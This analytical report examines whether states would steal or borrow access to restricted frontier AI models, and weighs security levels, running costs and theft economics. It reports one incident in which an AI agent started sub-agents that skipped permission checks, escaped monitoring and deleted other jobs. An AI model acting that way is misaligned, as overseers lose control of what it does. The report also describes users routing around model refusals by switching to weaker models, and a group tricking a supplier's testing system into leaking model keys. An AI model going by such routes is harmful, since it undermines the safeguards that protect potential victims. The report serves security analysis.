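For many purposes a borrowed account would be nearly as good as the weights, and much easier to get. Mythos has fewer safeguards against hacking than Fable, and Anthropic supplies the chips. In the earlier example, a group whose borrowed account worked half the time would average 85 units, so a stolen copy would add 15 instead of 30. However, Anthropic now keeps prompts for 30 days, and heavy use from an unexpected place could expose both the spy and the contractor. A borrowed account is most useful for a few valuable jobs that don't reveal much,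 such as looking for flaws in common software. It would be a poor tool for planning a war or running thousands of intrusions.

### Zhipu's move to weaker safeguards

Zhipu, a determined user, switched from Fable to less protected models when Fable's safeguards worked. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company had built practice hacking problems from public collections of known vulnerabilities, and it wanted a leading American model to solve them so it could train on the answers.

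According to Anthropic, the employees gave up on Fable, then collected solutions from another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. They correctly believed Opus 4.6 was less protected, because it had no classifiers that block hacking requests. Anthropic had protected its newest public model, but an older one was still good enough to help a competitor.

Others have made similar choices. The researcher planning bird flu experiments resorted to Anthropic's weakest models, and the platform for life scientists automatically sent sensitive questions to more permissive models.

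This suggests that people often respond to a refusal by looking for the next best model. But Anthropic can see when someone moves from Fable to Opus, not when they switch to a private open-weight model or start planning a break-in. The move to a weaker hosted model will therefore tend to look more common in its records than it is.

Zhipu's case is also weak evidence of what a state hacking unit would do. The company needed large numbers of worked answers for training, and slightly weaker answers could still improve its own model. A spy trying to break into one well-protected network may need the best model or no model at all. Zhipu could also turn to capable American models with weaker safeguards than Fable's. If every American developer put safeguards as strong as Fable's on all its capable models, the same employees would have had to rely on their own research, buy other people's conversations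 with the models or find a way to get the weights. This case doesn't show which they would have chosen.

### GTG-50020's search for a pre-release Claude

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal group, responded more aggressively. It had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million from it through extortion or sale. It then used the same skills against the AI industry to try to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

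The group tricked a supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several companies' models, and immediately began using those keys instead of its own to run its attacks. It repeated the method, with small changes, on about thirty AI companies, but never gained access to the unreleased Claude.

This case shows that restricting a model can lead people to commit crimes to get it. Anthropic says other hackers have also tried to reach restricted models through suppliers, outside testers and trusted access programmes. But GTG-50020's route led towards an account rather than the weights, since a supplier that tests a hosted model normally has keys for sending it requests and doesn't need the weights. Even if the group had found the right key, it could have used the model only until Anthropic noticed.

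We also can't infer how a state would behave from the group's willingness to attack thirty companies in four days. Criminals looking for money can work quickly and noisily because they lose little if most attempts fail. An intelligence service that wanted the weights would probably choose one developer and try to stay hidden for months, since an obvious failure could lead the whole industry to tighten its defences. A service that only wanted to use the model might copy GTG-50020's approach of attacking suppliers, or buy a key from the criminals who trade in them.

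### Unreleased models as targets

Before Mythos existed, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief argued that unreleased models were the real danger to American interests and that public attention to products like ChatGPT was misplaced. It predicted that China would want developers' internal models, both future products still in testing and specialised systems that help with AI research. It also described how a thief could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. These would be easier than the original for Chinese developers to offer to many users, given their shortage of advanced chips.

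The article supports its warning with two earlier incidents. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI worked, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither incident involved stealing a finished model's weights, but both suggest that secrets inside AI companies attract thieves.

An unreleased model is attractive to steal because ordinary accounts don't give access to it. How long this advantage lasts depends on whether and when the developer releases the model. If the developer plans to sell it to everyone in two months, and a thief needs two months to get a copy running, the thief gains almost nothing for ordinary work.

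Hacking ability can stay scarce for longer. A state that stole Mythos 5 just before June would have kept its lead when Fable came out, because Fable's safeguards held back the same abilities. The lead would have lasted until November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Britain's AI Security Institute found had caught up. That is about five months, minus the time needed to set up the stolen copy.

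The argument that unreleased models are the most likely targets is strongest for a model that automates AI research and is never sold. But a state can only want such a model if it knows or suspects the model exists, so a developer that keeps quiet about its best internal system gives spies less to target.

Anthropic published what Mythos Preview could do so that defenders would take the threat seriously, but kept the model from almost everyone. A Chinese technology commentator, in an article translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, observed that Anthropic was "telling you exactly how strong that model is" without letting people use it. This combination could increase demand for stolen weights. But if Anthropic had stayed silent, governments and software makers would have had less warning to prepare. The secret might not have lasted anyway, since Fortune learned of Mythos from a publicly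 accessible database before Anthropic announced it.

### Reactions in China and elsewhere

ChinaTalk collected Chinese reactions in April from technology media, an anonymous security researcher and consultants. Most took Anthropic's claims seriously, and the researcher thought it made sense to let large companies strengthen their defences first.

Founder Park, a publication for Chinese start-up founders, argued that if developers stopped offering their best models to the public, weaker companies could no longer distil them and would struggle to learn how they worked. It dismissed as an illusion the idea that other companies, especially Chinese ones, would soon catch up. If its prediction came true, a stolen copy would be worth more to companies like Zhipu and Moonshot because they would have lost a cheaper way to learn from the same model.

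China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, were more concerned with defence. Chinese banks, power companies and government offices use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. Members of Project Glasswing could learn about the flaws and fix them quickly. Chinese companies would have to find and patch them without that help, so the analysts thought China's systems would be exposed for longer.

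This gives a state a motive for theft that the misuse reports barely discuss. China might want a copy of Mythos to find flaws in its own networks before American spies used them. Chen Yixin, the head of China's security ministry, warned about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which shows that he was thinking about the danger to Chinese infrastructure. Still, the IDC analysts expected Chinese companies to rely on their own research, and none of the commentators in ChinaTalk's selection proposed stealing the model. The lack of such proposals isn't reassuring, because people planning a theft would be unlikely to say so in a trade publication.

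The June export controls briefly put America's allies in a similar position. Several foreign governments had planned to use the Anthropic models to improve their cyber defences. When the models went offline, Japan increased its contacts with OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Fortune reported that the cutoff also strengthened calls for sovereign AI, models that a country controls itself. Japan could turn to other American companies within days, an option that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would not have for a restricted model.

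## What stealing and running a model would cost a state

A state that can't access a restricted model through any account may want to steal its weights, but it would have to copy them out of a guarded network and find chips to run them on. How hard they are to copy depends mostly on the developer's defences. Running the model takes servers, engineers and electricity, but costs surprisingly little if only a few people use it.

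### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades developers by the most capable attacker they can probably stop from stealing their model weights, and roughly estimates the people, time and money behind each kind of attack.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
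| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets leave out much of what a state's hackers can use in an operation, including the tools, spies and network access their service has built up over many years.

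Even the most capable intelligence service doesn't assign 1,000 people to every target. A developer at security level 4 might be safe from China or Russia as long as neither considered its weights a top priority, so the level it needs depends partly on how much states want them. Level 5 may not be available yet at any price. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, estimated that reaching it could take five years of research and huge investment.

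### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still vulnerable to skilled state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not verify this, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

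*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes the newspaper's main named source, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences. She said the defences were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what the companies would need against China.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterisation of the assessments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't easily check who can read the weights or whether the alarms work. But a reviewer without access can miss weaknesses as well as strengths.

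*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, similarly puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, and the talk from February 2024 put most of them at level 2 or 3. If these estimates are right, the companies have moved up at most one level in almost three years, while their models have become far more useful to hackers.

Rosen said that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should make them. They are already taking some steps, such as OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

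### What the developers promise to defend against

A security blogger's summary of Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company's current protections, called ASL-3, cover cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic says that no leading developer can stop such attackers yet. Level 3 on RAND's scale includes insiders, so Anthropic's description fits Rosen's remark that the company isn't fully at that level.

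The blogger lists ten controls that protect the weights. For example, two people must approve access, staff log in with physical security keys, and cloud administrators must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its network. A thief who could send only one megabit a second without setting off an alarm would need about 93 days to copy a terabyte, compared with about two hours at a gigabit a second. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls, and the public version doesn't show which six.

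A model's hacking ability doesn't raise the level of protection that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires. The policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its latest version took effect in July 2026. According to the blogger, it has no threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking accounts for more of the changes in the August report than anything else. Anthropic can still choose to guard a model like Mythos more closely than the policy requires.

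OpenAI and Google have tied a model's recommended security to its hacking ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for stronger security once a model reached a "high" level of hacking ability. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended roughly RAND's security level 2 for a model that gave serious help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 would not stop a crime syndicate or a state.

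The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic for relying on ASL-3 protections when it has an unreleased model, "Model 2", whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad. He also quotes the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy that stolen weights should not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have a lot of access. Anthropic's protections fall short of this because they do not cover theft by sophisticated insiders.

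Anthropic also expects restrictions on hosted access to make stealing weights more tempting. It reasons that checking customers' identities, limiting zero data retention and blocking distillation all make it harder to use its models' abilities without safeguards, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison. It also thinks defence will get harder as it adds data centres run by companies with uneven security.

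### How a state might get the file

Nevo's team at RAND interviewed about 30 security experts on who might steal weights and how. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo illustrated the danger from insiders with the example of a company where 50 employees can read the weights. If the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is almost two in three.

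Requiring two people's approval greatly reduces the risk from insiders. If each of 50 employees independently has a 98% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is about 64%. The chance that at least two are is about 26%, and those two would also have to find each other. The 98% is only an example, but a state can improve its odds by bribing or threatening employees, or by getting its own people hired.

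A state could also break in through a supplier. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The operation went undetected for about 14 months. Nevo attributes it to Cozy Bear, another name for Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that Anthropic cautiously linked to GTG-20006. GTG-20006, which reportedly used Claude, may therefore already have carried out the kind of operation that stealing weights would require.

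AI companies may be easier to attack than Microsoft was. Nevo called the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure", because the industry develops so quickly and outsiders rarely examine the code built into its chips. He also said that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. He assumed this gave China dozens or hundreds of zero-days, which Anthropic's protections don't cover. Some of the equipment is also very cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that secretly lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

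A lapse described in the August report shows how long an intruder might go unnoticed. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a broad task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and the company's automated monitoring didn't cover any of them. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs, probably by mistake, which a careful spy would avoid doing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such computers.

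Someone can get into a company's systems without reaching the model weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody accessed the weights.

China's hackers may recently have broken into better-guarded systems. The New York Times reported on 4 December, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several government agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify this either, and China has generally denied such accusations. If the report is right, a company at level 3 can't count on keeping the same hackers out.

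### The cost of running a copy

The big developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so an open-weight model is a better starting point. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they need about a terabyte of memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so the model barely fits.

The remaining 128 gigabytes or so must hold the text the model is working on. A long hacking task can fill this quickly, so the operator might need a second server. Storing each weight in half a byte would also free a lot of memory, but the model would lose some accuracy.

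Suppose a server costs $400,000, uses 10 kilowatts and can serve 100 people at once. These are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Use | Servers | Chips | Purchase cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 8 | $400,000 | 10 kilowatts |
| Twenty copies for a hacking service | 20 | 160 | $8 million | 200 kilowatts |
| A public service with a million people online at once | 10,000 | 80,000 | $4 billion | 100 megawatts |

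Any of the four states could afford to run twenty copies of the model. Only a country with a large AI industry could offer the model to the public, and it would have to take most of the chips it needed away from other work.

Twenty servers could run about 345 intrusions a day if each server produced 2,000 tokens a second and each intrusion took 10 million tokens. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations in its whole campaign. The hackers would run short of people to choose targets and check results long before they ran short of computing power.

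Harder jobs can take much more computing power. If an intrusion took a billion tokens, the same servers could manage only three or four a day. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, points out that the strongest AI abilities increasingly depend on running models for longer. It argues that this favours attackers, who can concentrate their computing power on a few chosen targets while defenders have to protect everything.

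A closed model might be several times larger than Kimi K2. One with ten trillion weights would need at least nine linked servers, costing about $3.6 million. Twenty copies would cost $72 million. China or Russia could still afford that, but it would be a serious expense for North Korea.

A state would also need engineers who could write software to run an unfamiliar model. Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips from Google and Amazon, so a thief with Nvidia chips might have to adapt the model. US export controls and sanctions make the best chips harder to buy, but a government can smuggle in a few servers much more easily than 10,000. It could also rent servers abroad, but would then be storing the stolen weights on someone else's computers.

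### How soon a copy falls behind

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking, so a stolen copy's lead doesn't last long. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, June 2026) reported that the United States had at most six to twelve months before China could compete with Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. On some hacking tests, Chinese developers needed less time than that.

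The lead also depends on when the thief gets the weights. This table assumes that setting them up takes two months and that open-weight models catch up four to seven months after the closed model's release.

| When the thief gets the weights | When the copy is ready | How long it stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | On release day | 4–7 months |
| On release day | Two months after release | 2–5 months |
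| Three months after release | Five months after release | 0–2 months |

Slow copying can therefore protect a developer even if the developer never catches the thief. If the thief starts on release day and copying takes 93 days, most or all of the advantage is gone by the time the thief has a working copy.

A thief who stays inside the developer's network could steal new models as they come out. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for longer than Anthropic took to release four versions of Opus. With that much time, a state might get almost the same upgrades as a paying customer from a single break-in. But each large transfer would give the developer another chance to notice.

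### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The four states differ in how able they are to steal a model and in what they could do with it. These judgements are rough because none of the states publishes its plans or how many chips it has.

| State | Strongest route to the weights | Chips | Main use for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Large hacking services and a supply of zero-days | Enough for many copies, despite export controls | Helping its own AI developers, and secret hacking |
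| Russia | Long, patient attacks through suppliers | Enough for a hacking service | Espionage, especially on closed networks |
| Iran | Phishing and false identities | Probably enough for a few copies | Espionage and military work |
| North Korea | Workers who get jobs under false names | Probably enough for a few copies | Theft of money, and perhaps selling the weights |

China has the best chance of stealing the weights and could do the most with them. Its hacking units would gain less than its AI companies, which already make the strongest open-weight models. The companies could use a stolen model to train their own and help with their research. CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that hackers linked to China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, which fits that motive but doesn't show that they were after weights. China also has the most to lose if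 caught, since its companies sell abroad and still want American chips.

Russia probably has the skill to steal a model, but it would use the copy mainly for spying and war, since it lacks the chips to run a large public service. It is already under heavy sanctions, so getting caught would hurt it less than it would hurt China. Both Russia and Iran can download Chinese open-weight models, which limits what they would gain from theft. Iranian groups have had a lot of success with phishing, but breaking into a well-guarded AI company and staying there for months would be much harder.

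North Korea is easy to underestimate as a thief and seller of model weights. Its workers already get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and one hired by an AI developer or its supplier would start with some insider access. The country has little trade to lose and plenty of experience turning stolen property into money. But an ordinary remote job wouldn't give anyone access to the weights, and a buyer would have to trust that the stolen copy was real and still worth having.

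### When theft would pay

Theft is worthwhile when the average gain from an attempt exceeds its cost plus the expected penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 20% chance of success and that a stolen copy, after running costs, would be worth $500 million more to it than its best alternative. The attempt would cost $10 million, about what RAND allows for a standard state operation, and the expected penalty would be $50 million.

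With a 20% chance of success, stealing a copy worth $500 million more than the alternative brings an average gain of $100 million. The state would pay $60 million, so the theft is worthwhile. If a new open-weight model halved the copy's extra value to $250 million, the average gain would fall to $50 million and the theft would no longer be worthwhile. At these odds, the copy has to be worth at least $300 million more than the alternative to justify an attempt.

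| Invented case | Chance of success | Extra value of the copy | Average gain | Cost and penalty | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $500 million | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
| A better open-weight model appears | 20% | $250 million | $50 million | $60 million | No |
| The developer improves its defences | 10% | $500 million | $50 million | $60 million | No |
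| The same better open-weight model, but a state with less to lose | 20% | $250 million | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |

The cost of running the copy hardly affects these results, since running twenty copies of a model the size of Kimi K2 would cost $8 million, less than 2% of the $500 million. The developer's security affects them much more. If a developer really reached level 5, even a $1 billion operation would probably fail, and a copy worth an extra $500 million would not repay that cost even if success were certain.

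The extra value of a copy is the hardest number to estimate. Banerjee thought a buyer might pay more than $100 million. If the extra value were only $100 million, the average gain would be $20 million, and the theft would lose money. The attempt would be easier to justify if a copy were worth the hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs that Nevo mentioned, but mainly for a country that builds its own models. On these figures, China's AI industry has a stronger financial reason for theft than a Russian hacking unit does. But a government preparing for war might accept a loss that a company would not.

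A break-in could also be worthwhile for reasons other than the weights. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, as Faisal reports. A state that broke into one of these companies for those discoveries might also take the weights. It would already have paid for most of the operation, so the weights could be worth taking even if they added only modest value.
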